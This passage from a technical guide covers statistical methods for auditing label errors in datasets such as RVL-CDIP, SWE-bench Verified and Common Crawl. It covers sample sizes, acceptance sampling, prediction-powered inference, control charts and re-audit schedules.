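The trials also had much less to correct. Verification changed 0.36% of the fields it covered in I-SPY COVID, while the full review of RVL-CDIP found problems with 10.5% of the labels, almost 30 times the rate. The trials therefore don't show that correcting a dataset like RVL-CDIP is a waste of money, and models trained on its corrected pages were far better at recognizing handwriting.

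Averaging helps even less with retrieval collections, because an answer may depend on a single document, such as the French directive with the wrong period for keeping records.

ADAMON's evidence that partial checks can show how common problems are should hold for AI data too, as long as the auditor chooses the records at random. A sample can also help the auditor find errors in records that nobody has read, if those errors follow a pattern that the auditor can recognize from the sample. In RVL-CDIP, a reviewer who noticed one "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" page labeled "advertisement" could find hundreds more with a text search. The first one is hard to notice, though, because only 494 of the 400,000 pages have wording like that. A random sample of 1,000 would typically include one or two, and a reviewer could easily take them for isolated mistakes.

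## How large must an audit sample be?

Most audits need between a few hundred and a few thousand randomly chosen records, and the size of the dataset hardly matters. If 300 random records contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. Measuring an error rate of about 10% to within one percentage point takes about 3,460 records. Auditors need more records if they pick them in batches or want a separate result for each category. A larger sample doesn't correct for reviewers who misjudge the records. A program that flags suspicious records can reduce the work, but only if the auditor also checks some of the records it didn't flag.

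### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose an archivist checks 300 random pages from a large archive and finds no wrong labels. If 1% of the archive's labels were wrong, each page would have a 99% chance of being labeled correctly, and the chance of finding no errors in 300 pages would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A higher error rate would make that result less likely. The archivist can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the labels are wrong.

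If a sample of n records contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to set an upper limit on the rate of drug side effects that nobody in a trial had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. To show that an error rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 records without an error. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so a limit of 1% requires 460 error-free records instead of 300.

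The rule applies only to a sample with no errors. If the archivist finds one error, she needs a sample of about 470 records to support the same 1% limit.

### Measuring an error rate

When errors are common, the auditor usually wants an estimate with a margin of error. The standard formula for 95% confidence is:

records needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

For an error rate p of 10% and a margin of one percentage point, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.01², or about 3,460 records. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the sample to about 13,830. Rarer errors need fewer records for the same margin in percentage points, but more for the same relative precision. Measuring a 1% error rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 38,000 records.

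The auditor has to guess the error rate before choosing a sample size. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), which describes how linguists can check labels from a language model, uses an expected accuracy of 96% and a margin of error of one percentage point, which requires about 1,475 records. If the true accuracy were 90%, the same sample would have a margin of about 1.5 points. An auditor with no idea of the rate can assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, and check 9,604 records for the same one-point margin.

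The formula is unreliable for small samples with few errors. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend exact methods instead, and show how imprecise estimates from small samples are. If 5% of a 1,000-record dataset is wrong, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, almost as large as the error rate itself. Klie and colleagues also found that few papers reported an error rate for their annotations. None of those that did gave a margin of error or, where only part of the data was checked, justified the sample size.

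A better example comes from clinical trials, where Nahm and colleagues sampled 3,500 values per visit. They assumed 50 errors per 10,000 values and wanted a margin of error of 20 per 10,000, which required about 3,400 values.

### Why the size of the dataset hardly matters

The formula above doesn't include the size of the dataset. A random record from a dataset with a 10% error rate has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether the dataset has a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. Size matters only when the sample is a large part of the dataset, because the auditor then has few unread records left to be uncertain about. The finite population correction allows for this, where n₀ is the uncorrected sample size and N is the number of records in the dataset:

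records needed = n₀ ÷ (1 + (n₀ − 1) ÷ N)

The table shows how many records an auditor would have to check to measure a 10% error rate to within one point.

| Dataset | Records in the dataset | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's archive | 1,000 | 776 |
| ImageNet's validation set | 50,000 | 3,234 |
| RVL-CDIP | 400,000 | 3,428 |
| Italian and French pages in FineWeb-2 | 599 million | 3,458 |

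Checking a fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule. Checking 5% would mean reading too few pages at the firm (50) and far too many web pages (about 30 million).

### Records that come in batches

It is often easier to pull whole batches than single records, for example 20 consecutive pages from each of several boxes. But the same clerk probably labeled all the pages in a box and repeated the same mistakes, so the twentieth page adds less information than the first. The design effect measures the loss:

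design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of records in each batch, and ρ is the correlation between records in the same batch. It is 0 if those records are no more alike than records from different batches, and 1 if every batch is either entirely correct or entirely wrong. With batches of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so the archivist would need about 10,000 pages instead of 3,460.

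Reading more of a single batch helps very little. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 pages from one box are worth about nine independent pages, and no number of pages from that box is worth more than ten. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the same formula to people's ratings of chatbots. It found almost no loss of information in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, because few prompts were repeated.

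Nahm and colleagues' epilepsy audit had a more serious problem because its 3,250 values came from only five patients. Even a correlation of 0.01 between values from the same patient would give a design effect of about 7.5, making the sample equivalent to about 430 independent values. The reported rate of 428 errors per 10,000 is therefore much less certain than it would be if all 3,250 values were independent.

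An auditor who draws single records at random from the whole dataset avoids this loss, even if the errors are concentrated in a few batches. Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole sentences as records rather than single words or phrases, and whole images rather than the boxes drawn on them, because labels within a sentence or image often depend on one another.

### Small categories

A sample large enough for a whole dataset may be too small for its categories. RVL-CDIP has 16 categories of about equal size, so a random sample of 3,460 pages would include about 216 from each. For a category with a 10% error rate, the margin of error would be four points instead of one. Reducing it to one point in every category would take about 48,600 pages. A category that makes up 1% of a dataset would have about 35 records in a sample of 3,460, and even if all 35 were right, its error rate could be as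 high as 8%.

Rare categories may be the ones that matter. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which AI labels biological cells and experts review some of them. The system controls the error rate separately for each cell type because some types are rare but medically important.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) examines wildlife records from Kenya of the kind used to calculate conservation payments. Confusing two common, closely related species hardly affects the payment, but labeling cattle as lions adds a rare species that may not be there. Correcting the labels lowered the diversity score from 8.16 to 4.94. An overall error rate would not have shown how much the mistakes inflated the score.

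### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose 2% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, and reviewers miss 20% of the errors and reject 1% of the correct labels. In 10,000 records, they would find 160 of the 200 errors and reject 98 correct labels, so they would report an error rate of 2.6%.

The result is too high because the reviewers mistakenly reject some of the many correct labels. If 10% of the labels were wrong, the same reviewers would report only 8.9%. Overestimation is worst when errors are very rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of posts break a platform's rules, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the reported figure.

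An auditor who knows how often the reviewers make each kind of mistake can correct the result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the usual formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true error rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of errors caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the corrected error rate is (2.58% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or 2%. But this result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. An auditor who assumed a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 1% would get a corrected error rate of 0.7%, and one who assumed zero would get 3.2%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 records already known to be correct, which may be more work than the audit itself.

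*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. Of the 94 dissimilar pairs that people had checked, the model had wrongly called three similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2% with a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%. That estimate would be far too imprecise for a dataset with 2% wrong labels. The formula also assumes that the reviewer is equally reliable on unchecked records.

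*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when a reviewer rejects right labels almost as often as wrong ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. The formula is useless if the reviewer flags nothing, as happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026) with one batch of an automatic check on AI agents that handle transactions.

Using a language model as the reviewer and correcting its mistakes this way seldom saves human work. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For 50 of the 56 pairings, measuring the judge's error rates would have taken at least as many human checks as checking a random sample of answers. The same was true of every pairing on a test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about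 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human checks as the random sample. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have been right almost as often.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

An auditor who only has to decide whether a batch of labels is good enough to use can do so by acceptance sampling, without estimating the error rate. The US military first used this method for equipment deliveries. The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one, then limits the chance of rejecting a good batch (the producer's risk) and the chance of accepting a bad one (the consumer's risk).

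Suppose an error rate of 2% is acceptable and 5% is not, and the auditor wants a producer's risk of at most 5% and a consumer's risk of at most 10%. If a single error is enough to reject the batch, no sample size meets both conditions. The auditor would have to check at least 45 records to catch a bad batch 90% of the time, but no more than two to accept a good one 95% of the time. The auditor therefore allows one error, then two, and so on until some sample size meets both conditions. Klie and colleagues give a plan of 305 records for a collection of about 25,000 film reviews. If the auditor accepts the batch with ten errors or fewer, a batch with 2% wrong labels has about a 4.5% chance of rejection, one with 5% has about a 10% chance of acceptance, and one with 3.5% is about as likely to be accepted as rejected.

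A sequential plan can require far fewer records because the auditor decides after each one whether to accept the batch, reject it or keep sampling. The usual version compares how well the results so far fit the two error rates. An error is 2.5 times as likely at 5% as at 2%, so the auditor multiplies a running ratio by 2.5 for each error. Each correct label multiplies it by 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97. For the risks above, the auditor accepts the batch when the ratio falls below about 0.105 and rejects it when the ratio rises above 18. If no errors turn up, the auditor accepts the batch after 73 records, and each error found adds about 30 correct records to the number needed for acceptance. Four errors in the first 28 records are enough for rejection.

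If the true error rate lies between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, a sequential check can take very long, so Klie and colleagues stop it at the size of the single-sample plan. They tested the plans on two datasets where earlier researchers had counted the errors. The table shows the average number of records checked, with an acceptable rate of 2% and an unacceptable rate of 5%.

| Method | CoNLL 2003, news sentences (6.4% wrong) | IMDB, film reviews (2.0% wrong) |
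|---|---|---|
| Estimating the rate to within two points | 288 to 443 | 260 to 501 |
| Single-sample plan | 278 | 305 |
| Sequential plan with a limit | 98 | 155 |

The range in the first row depends on whether the auditor expects an error rate of 2% or 5%. Klie and colleagues conclude that acceptance sampling can cut the number of checks by up to half. Most of that reduction comes from stopping early, since the single-sample plan for IMDB requires more records than the estimate that needs the fewest. An auditor who only accepts or rejects a batch also learns less about its error rate.

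Dataset builders still use simpler rules. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark whose annotators judge videos, the builders checked 20% of each batch of annotations and had someone else redo the batch if more than 10% of the checked annotations were wrong. How strict this rule is depends on batch size. If 20% of the annotations are wrong, a batch of 100 has about an 18% chance of passing, while a batch of 1,000 has almost none. Official standards can be lenient too. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) calculates that some of the small samples recommended by ISO 2859-1, an international standard for acceptance sampling, have a consumer's risk close to 100%.

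Acceptance sampling also requires records with a right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applied a similar test to annotators who choose the better of two chatbot responses. When the responses were about equally good, even a careful annotator often disagreed with the expert, so careful annotators were hard to tell from careless ones. Checking enough records to tell them apart reliably could cost as much as having the experts do the annotation.

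### Stopping early with an estimate

An auditor who wants an error rate can also stop early by using a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. These intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, which are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. An auditor who recalculates an ordinary interval after every record and stops when the result looks good has many more chances to be wrong.

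ATLAS, a method from Lin and colleagues, predicts which groups of records are likely to contain errors and checks more records from the groups where the outcome is least certain. It lets the auditor stop at any time. On 33,403 Kenyan wildlife labels, it typically took 603 checks to measure the error rate to within two points. An earlier method that also allowed stopping at any time took 4,021, and an ordinary fixed-size sample would have taken about 1,480. ATLAS needed so few checks because errors clustered at particular camera stations. On labels from ReImageNet, it took 1,394 checks, while a fixed-size sample would have taken only 748, so being able to stop at any time can nearly double the number of checks.

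### Using an algorithm's flags

A program's flags divide a dataset into two groups, or strata. The auditor takes a random sample from each group and weights the results by the size of the group:

estimated error rate = (share flagged × error rate in the flagged sample) + (share not flagged × error rate in the unflagged sample)

In the firm's archive, the program flagged 50 of the 1,000 pages. Suppose the archivist reads all 50 and finds 40 wrong labels, then reads 190 of the other 950 and finds 8. The estimated error rate for the archive is 5% × 80% plus 95% × 4.2%, or 8%. The sample also implies about 40 errors among the unflagged pages, so the program's recall is about 50%.

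Stratification makes the estimate more precise when the two groups have very different error rates. The auditor can divide the checks in proportion to the size of each group, or use Neyman allocation, which takes more from groups where right and wrong labels are more evenly mixed. Each group's share of the checks is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), where W is its share of the dataset and p is its error rate. The number of checks, compared with a simple random sample, is then:

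(sum of W × √(p(1 − p)) over both groups)² ÷ (overall p × (1 − overall p))

A weak detector might flag 5% of the records in a dataset with an error rate of 11.8%, half of them correctly, which is similar to confident learning's performance on RVL-CDIP. The flagged group contributes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The other 95% of the records have an error rate of 9.8% and contribute 0.282. The sum squared is 0.0944, and dividing by 0.118 × 0.882 gives 0.91. The detector therefore reduces the required sample by only 9%, because most of the errors are still among the unflagged records.

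A strong detector with 80% precision and 90% recall would flag 13.3% of the same dataset and leave an error rate of 1.4% in the rest. The flagged and unflagged groups contribute 0.053 and 0.100, and the same calculation gives 0.23, a saving of 77%.

A badly divided sample can require more checks than one that ignores the flags. With the weak detector, an auditor who took half the checks from the flagged records would need 54% more checks than with a simple random sample. Choi and colleagues found the same problem when they used GPT-5.5's stated confidence to divide its answers into groups. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of checks, but 2.5 when the number was proportional to the group's size. Neyman allocation with perfect knowledge of each group reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.4 points.

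In practice, nobody knows each group's error rate in advance. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tried using a small pilot sample to learn how best to divide the full sample among the groups. A cautious version of this method reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They recommend starting with proportional sampling.

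### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the flags to adjust the estimate after the auditor has checked an ordinary random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method under that name, although survey statisticians had long used an equivalent one. The auditor starts with the share of records that the program flagged and corrects it by the program's average mistake in the sample:

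estimated error rate = share flagged in the whole dataset + (error rate in the sample − share flagged in the sample)

The strong detector flags 13.3% of the records. If the sample shows that it flags 1.5 points too many, the estimated error rate is 11.8%. This is more precise than the sample's error rate alone, because if the sample happens to contain too many bad records, it probably also contains too many flagged ones, and the two excesses mostly cancel out.

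With a poor detector, the correction can add more uncertainty than it removes. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore weights the flags by how useful they are. For yes/no flags and a large dataset, the best weight is the difference in error rate between flagged and unflagged records, which is 0.40 for the weak detector and 0.79 for the strong one. The table shows how many records an auditor would need to check to measure the 11.8% error rate to within one percentage point.

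| Method | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, no weight | 4,360 | 1,460 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 3,700 | 1,260 |
| Stratified sample, proportional | 3,700 | 1,260 |
| Stratified sample, Neyman allocation | 3,630 | 910 |

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), the saving with the best weight is roughly the squared correlation between the flags and the errors. That is 7% for the weak detector and 68% for the strong one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests using the method when the squared correlation is at least 0.4, far above the weak detector's 0.07.

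The weight also has to be estimated from the sample, and a small sample may give a bad estimate. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that only large samples guarantee better intervals than human checks alone, although *PPI++* describes its intervals as always better. For normally distributed data, the intervals are better only if the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 checks and 0.04 for 500. The risk of getting worse intervals is therefore greatest in audits of a few dozen records.

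*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches, which helps when a program is more reliable on some kinds of record than on others. If the program outputs only yes or no and the auditor stratifies by that output, combining them adds nothing, because every record in a group has the same prediction. Even with detailed scores, the gain may be small. After Liu and colleagues divided records into ten groups by score, the best simple correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

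### Why unflagged records always need checking

An auditor who reads every record that the weak detector flags, and nothing else, learns that 2.5% of the dataset is mislabeled and another 2.5% is labeled correctly. The labels on the other 95% could all be correct or all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%. Even Neyman allocation puts most of its checks on unflagged records, 92% with the weak detector and 65% with the strong one. ATLAS also concentrates on doubtful groups, but it always gives every unread record some chance of being selected.

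Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, show how much a small check of the unflagged records can change an audit's result. They used seven language models, each with three prompts, to check 12,726 labels for products in an online store. The majority vote agreed with the original label in 11,310 cases, and people reviewed the other 1,416. If all the unreviewed labels were right, the original labels would be 92.6% accurate. An expert then checked 400 of the unreviewed labels and found 12 wrong. After weighting for how they chose the 400, the researchers lowered the estimated accuracy to 90.5%, which raises the estimated number of wrong labels from 946 to about 1,210.

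The expert found no errors in the 100 sampled labels on which all 21 votes had agreed. Scarinci and colleagues list such labels as 100% accurate, but by the rule of three, up to 3% of them could be wrong. The votes were unanimous for about 4,600 products, so more than 130 of those labels could be wrong.

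## How often should a dataset be audited again?

A dataset that no longer changes needs a new audit only when something else changes, such as its use, the criteria for its labels or the quality of the available reference standard. A dataset that keeps growing needs regular checks because new data can bring new errors. How often to check depends on how many errors each check misses, since frequent weak checks can remove errors as fast as rare thorough ones. Repeating the same check more often does not help with errors that it misses every time.

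### Datasets that no longer change

If nobody edits the firm's 1,000 scanned pages, the same 80 labels will still be wrong next year, so repeating the audit would mostly produce the same result. A second reader might find errors that the first one overlooked, but it would be better to have both read the pages now than to wait a year.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems for testing AI models, needed a second audit. OpenAI created it in 2024 from an older set of problems. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these, three to a problem, and removed those with faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company audited the set again because progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had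 not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the problem left open, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

Better models made these faults easier to notice. When a model fails 400 of the 500 problems, the 82 faulty ones can account for only about a fifth of its failures. When it fails about 95, as the best model did by early 2026, they could account for most of them. Another warning sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because it had seen information about the solutions in training. The engineers audited only 138 problems that o3 often failed, leaving 362 unaudited, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole dataset. The 82 faulty problems they found are 16.4% of the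 500.

A new use can expose old errors too. In 2021, the National Library of Norway was preparing to train language models on web text that Common Crawl had collected in 2013. In a forum post, *Character encoding errors in old dumps*, de la Rosa (2021) reported that the text had many garbled characters that nobody could repair because the original information was gone. A developer working only in English could have used the same text with much less trouble, but Norwegian depends on letters such as å and ø.

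A dataset also needs another audit when its labeling criteria change. If the firm decides that an invoice typed out as a letter is always an invoice, someone has to recheck the pages labeled "letter". A derivative dataset needs its own audit because its error rate can be much higher than its source's. One of Guo's filters raised the error rate on ImageNet images from 11% to 61%.

The senders' addresses in the firm's records go out of date even if nobody edits the file. If 10% of the senders move each year and a clerk checks every address once a year, about 10% of the addresses are out of date just before each check and none are just after, so the average is about 5%. The addresses therefore need to be checked on a schedule, even if the page labels don't.

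### How long does an error last?

Suppose the firm now adds pages every day, and somebody rechecks the whole archive every T months. Each check finds any given error with probability r, and the checker corrects it at once. If new errors arrive evenly over time, an error waits T/2 months on average for its first check. Finding it takes 1/r checks on average, and each one after the first adds T months:

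average wait = T/2 + T × (1/r − 1) = T × (1/r − 1/2)

With a thorough check every six months that finds 90% of errors, the average wait before an error is found is 6 × (1.11 − 0.5), or 3.7 months. With a monthly check that finds only 25%, it is 1 × (4 − 0.5), or 3.5 months. A cheap program that runs every month can match the average wait of a careful review twice a year, but somebody has to deal with its false alarms every month. About 3.2% of errors also last for more than a year under the monthly program, compared with 1% under the six-monthly review.

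The number of errors in the archive at a typical moment is the average wait multiplied by the number of new errors a month. With 40 new errors a month, the archive contains about 147 errors under the six-monthly review and 140 under the monthly one.

The formula also shows which improvement would help most. Even a perfect six-monthly review would leave errors in place for three months on average, so raising r from 0.9 to 1 would save only about three weeks. Doing the same review every three months would halve the wait to 1.8 months. For the monthly program, doubling r to 0.5 would cut the wait from 3.5 months to 1.5.

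The order of checking also matters. Suppose a reader finds every error on the pages they check but has time for only a quarter of the archive each month. If they pick those pages at random each time, r is 0.25 and the average wait is 3.5 months. Taking the four quarters in turn requires the same amount of work, but every page gets checked every four months and the average wait falls to two months.

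Errors often arrive in bursts, for example when a firm imports a large batch of records. An auditor who checks just after the import can find most of its errors at once. If the audit happens just before the import, all of those errors stay in the dataset until the next audit.

In a retrieval collection, a correction may have to pass through several copies, each with its own delay. Suppose a journal retracts a paper, a database of retractions updates once a month, and a search tool reloads that database every three months. If the two schedules are unrelated, the retraction takes half a month on average to reach the database and another month and a half to reach the search tool.

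### Errors that every check misses

The waiting-time formula assumes that each check is a new chance to find the error. That is reasonable for a tired reader who overlooks a typing mistake, but not for a program that follows the same rule every time. Suppose the monthly program has an r of 0.25 because it always detects one kind of error, a quarter of the total, and never detects the rest. With 40 new errors a month, 360 undetected errors build up after a year and 720 after two, whereas the formula predicts a steady 140.

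Training a new model for each check may not reveal a systematic error in the labels, because the model can learn that error from them. All 45 classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP's original labels classified its placeholder pages as advertisements.

Collecting the data again doesn't help either if the fault is in the collecting program. Common Crawl, the subject of Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, regularly publishes new collections of web pages, known as crawls. The one from April 2025 has 2.74 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. Some faults recurred in crawl after crawl, as Common Crawl's *Errata* page shows:

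| Fault | Crawls affected |
|---|---|
| The software misread the character encoding of some pages when converting them to plain text | 2008 to 2016 |
| The software took a page's title from the last title tag instead of the first | 2013 to 2024 |
| A wrong setting excluded some country domains | September 2022 to October 2023 |

The page credits de la Rosa with reporting the encoding fault, more than four years after the last affected crawl. Rereading the collected pages would not have revealed the excluded domains, because the pages from those domains were missing.

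Common Crawl introduced its errata page in October 2024. It records faults there and adds a note to the original announcement of each affected crawl. When announcing the page, Common Crawl (2024) invited users to report problems but did not mention regular audits. Of the 21 faults listed, 11 have a named reporter. This system takes little effort, but a fault can last for years if nobody uses the data in a way that exposes it.

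An auditor can reduce this risk by occasionally changing the method. If a program normally checks the archive, a person could read a small random sample once or twice a year, including pages the program has passed many times.

### Charting the error rate

When a collection is too large to recheck in full, an auditor can read a sample of each month's new records and investigate further only if the error rate rises. This requires a trigger, a rule set in advance for when to act. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, puts the trigger at a level that the error rate would rarely reach by chance. Critical Manufacturing's *Fraction Defective*, a guide for users of factory software, gives the usual limits:

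limits = p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄ × (1 − p̄) ÷ n)

Here p̄ is the average error rate so far and n is the number of records in each sample.

Suppose an archivist reads 200 new pages a month and found 96 errors in 2,400 pages over the past year, an average of 4%. The upper limit is 4% + 3 × 1.39%, or 8.2%, which is just over 16 pages. The lower limit would be below zero, so the archivist sets it at zero. A month with 12 errors is within the limits and needs no special action. If a month has 17 or more, the archivist should look for a cause, such as a new clerk or a change in the instructions.

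If the true error rate stayed at 4%, a sample would have 17 or more errors only about once in 330 months. Setting the trigger high enough to make false alarms this rare also means that small changes take longer to detect. If the error rate doubled to 8%, about 43% of samples would reach the trigger, so the archivist would notice after 2.3 months on average. A rise to 6% would take about ten months to notice, or about two if the archivist read 800 pages a month instead of 200.

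Another option is a lower trigger that the error rate has to reach twice in a row. The TEMPER study of hospital visits used this rule for some of its warning signs, to separate lasting problems from temporary ones (Diaz-Montana, Cragg and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites*). If the archivist acted after two consecutive months with at least 13 errors, false alarms would be about as rare as before. The archivist would notice a rise to 6% in about eight months instead of ten, but noticing a rise to 8% would take slightly longer than before, 2.7 months.

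These limits assume that the error rate varies from month to month only by chance. If the pages come from a different office each month, ordinary differences between offices can set off the trigger. The archivist could keep a separate chart for each office.

A control chart also shows only changes. An error present from the start is part of the average, so Common Crawl's title fault would not have stood out in a chart that began after 2013. The excluded domains might have stood out if somebody had charted the number of pages from each country.

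### Warning signs in three cancer trials

The TEMPER study also recorded how triggers behave over several years. They were not very good at identifying hospitals with serious problems, but the records show how hard it is to choose thresholds. Diaz-Montana and colleagues describe 38 triggers, 31 of which a computer calculated from trial data. One fired when more than 1% of a site's data fields were missing or in question. Staff reviewed the results every three to six months, as was usual for these trials. The automatic triggers fired in 21% of 21,126 evaluations, but some never fired and one fired more than three-quarters of the time.

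In *Monitoring metrics over time*, Yorke-Edwards, Diaz-Montana and colleagues (2022) plotted each trigger at the sites that monitors visited. Each site's score was the number of triggers that had fired. The table shows what happened at the sites that staff had chosen because of high scores or specific concerns, and how many triggers never fired at any visited site.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
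|---|---|---|---|
| Score fell in the first report after the visit | 9 of 14 sites | 8 of 12 | 5 of 9 |
| Score had not risen again a year later | 7 of 9 sites | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Triggers that never fired | 3 | 7 | 0 |

In Trial 1, one trigger fired in every report for all 16 chosen sites and for 10 of the 16 comparison sites. A trigger that is nearly always on does little to help staff decide where to go. If a trigger never fires, staff have to look at the values behind it to tell whether all is well or the threshold is too high. Trial 2 had 17 triggers, but two of them accounted for most of the total score. In Trial 3, many triggers switched on and off between reports, and some comparison sites temporarily scored higher than the sites they were paired with.

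Scores fell after 22 of the 35 visits to chosen sites, but the visits may not have been the reason. Staff often chose a site when its score was unusually high, and such a score tends to fall without any action. The comparison sites can't show whether the visits lowered scores, because monitors visited them too and most already had scores of 0 or 1. Staff also changed three thresholds during the study, which could raise or lower a score without any change at the site. An auditor who adjusts a trigger should therefore record the date and keep the underlying figures.

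Some of the reports came too soon after a visit to show its effect. At one site in Trial 1, the score did not fall until a later report. An audit repeated before people have had time to make corrections shows little about whether they worked, though it may still catch new errors.

The trials did not compare review intervals, so their results can't show whether reviewing every three months is better than every six. Yorke-Edwards and colleagues list the frequency of review and the choice of thresholds as open questions. The arithmetic above can rule out poor schedules, but an auditor first has to measure r and the rate of new errors for each collection.

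### Tightening and relaxing the checks

Past results can also determine how strictly an auditor checks the next batch, as they do under the switching rules used in acceptance sampling. The classic rules are in the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), which covers "data or records" as well as equipment.

Inspectors start with normal inspection. If they reject two batches within any five consecutive batches, they switch to tightened inspection, and they return to normal after accepting five in a row. They may switch to reduced inspection after accepting ten batches in a row with few errors, if production is steady. One rejected batch ends reduced inspection. If they reject five batches under tightened inspection, they stop accepting batches this way until the supplier has dealt with the cause.

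The US Army stopped supporting this standard in 1995, but its successors have similar rules. The current international version, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also allows inspectors to skip randomly chosen batches from a supplier with a consistently good record.

Suppose a contractor labels pages for the firm in monthly batches of 2,000, and the firm considers an error rate of up to 1.5% acceptable. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the ISO plans for this case. The last two columns show the chance that a batch passes.

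| Inspection | Pages read | Errors allowed | Passes with 1.5% wrong | Passes with 4% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 50 | 3 | 99% | 86% |
| Normal | 125 | 5 | 99% | 62% |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 88% | 26% |

If the contractor's error rate rose to 4%, most batches would still pass normal inspection. The firm would switch to tightened inspection after about six batches on average, and stop accepting batches after about seven more. This would take about a year with monthly batches, or about three months with weekly batches of the same size, but the weekly schedule would require reading four times as many pages. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that inspectors who ignore the switching rules lose their protection. A firm that always used normal inspection would go on accepting 62% of these bad batches.

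The rules apply to a series of batches from one producer using one process, and ISO requires inspectors to treat each producer and process separately. A collection with several sources therefore needs a separate record for each; otherwise, a good record from one source could lead to lighter checks on another. For AI data, a new labeling contractor or a new version of a labeling model is a new process and should start with normal inspection. A change to the program that extracts text from web pages also counts as a new process, even if the pages come from the same sites.

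## How is an error corrected, and does the model follow?

Correcting a record changes the dataset but not the models already trained on it. Whoever corrects a record can relabel it, give it several labels, remove it or reduce its weight, and should log the change so that others can apply or undo it. A developer can then retrain the model from scratch, or use a method that takes less compute and often recovers much of the lost accuracy. Either can fail when the errors follow a pattern and the auditor has found only some of them, because the remaining errors still train the model to make the same mistake.

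### Four ways to treat a bad record

| Treatment | Example from the firm's archive | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel | An invoice labeled "letter" | The page, with one clear answer | Any remaining doubt about the new label |
| Allow several labels | An invoice typed out as a letter | The ambiguity | A simple right-or-wrong score |
| Remove | A hand-drawn map that fits no category | Consistent categories | The page, and perhaps most pages like it |
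| Reduce weight | A doubtful page nobody has time to check | Rare pages that may be right | Part of what correct pages could teach |

Several people's labels can be combined into a soft label, a number between 0 and 1. For pedestrians in KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people whether an object was a real human and 11 what it was doing, then multiplied the two shares. If 90% said it was human and 80% said it was standing or walking, its soft label was 0.72. Anyone who needs a yes or no still has to choose a cutoff. The original labels had missed 228 pedestrians at a cutoff of 0.5 but only 97 at 0.8, not counting very small figures or areas marked to be ignored.

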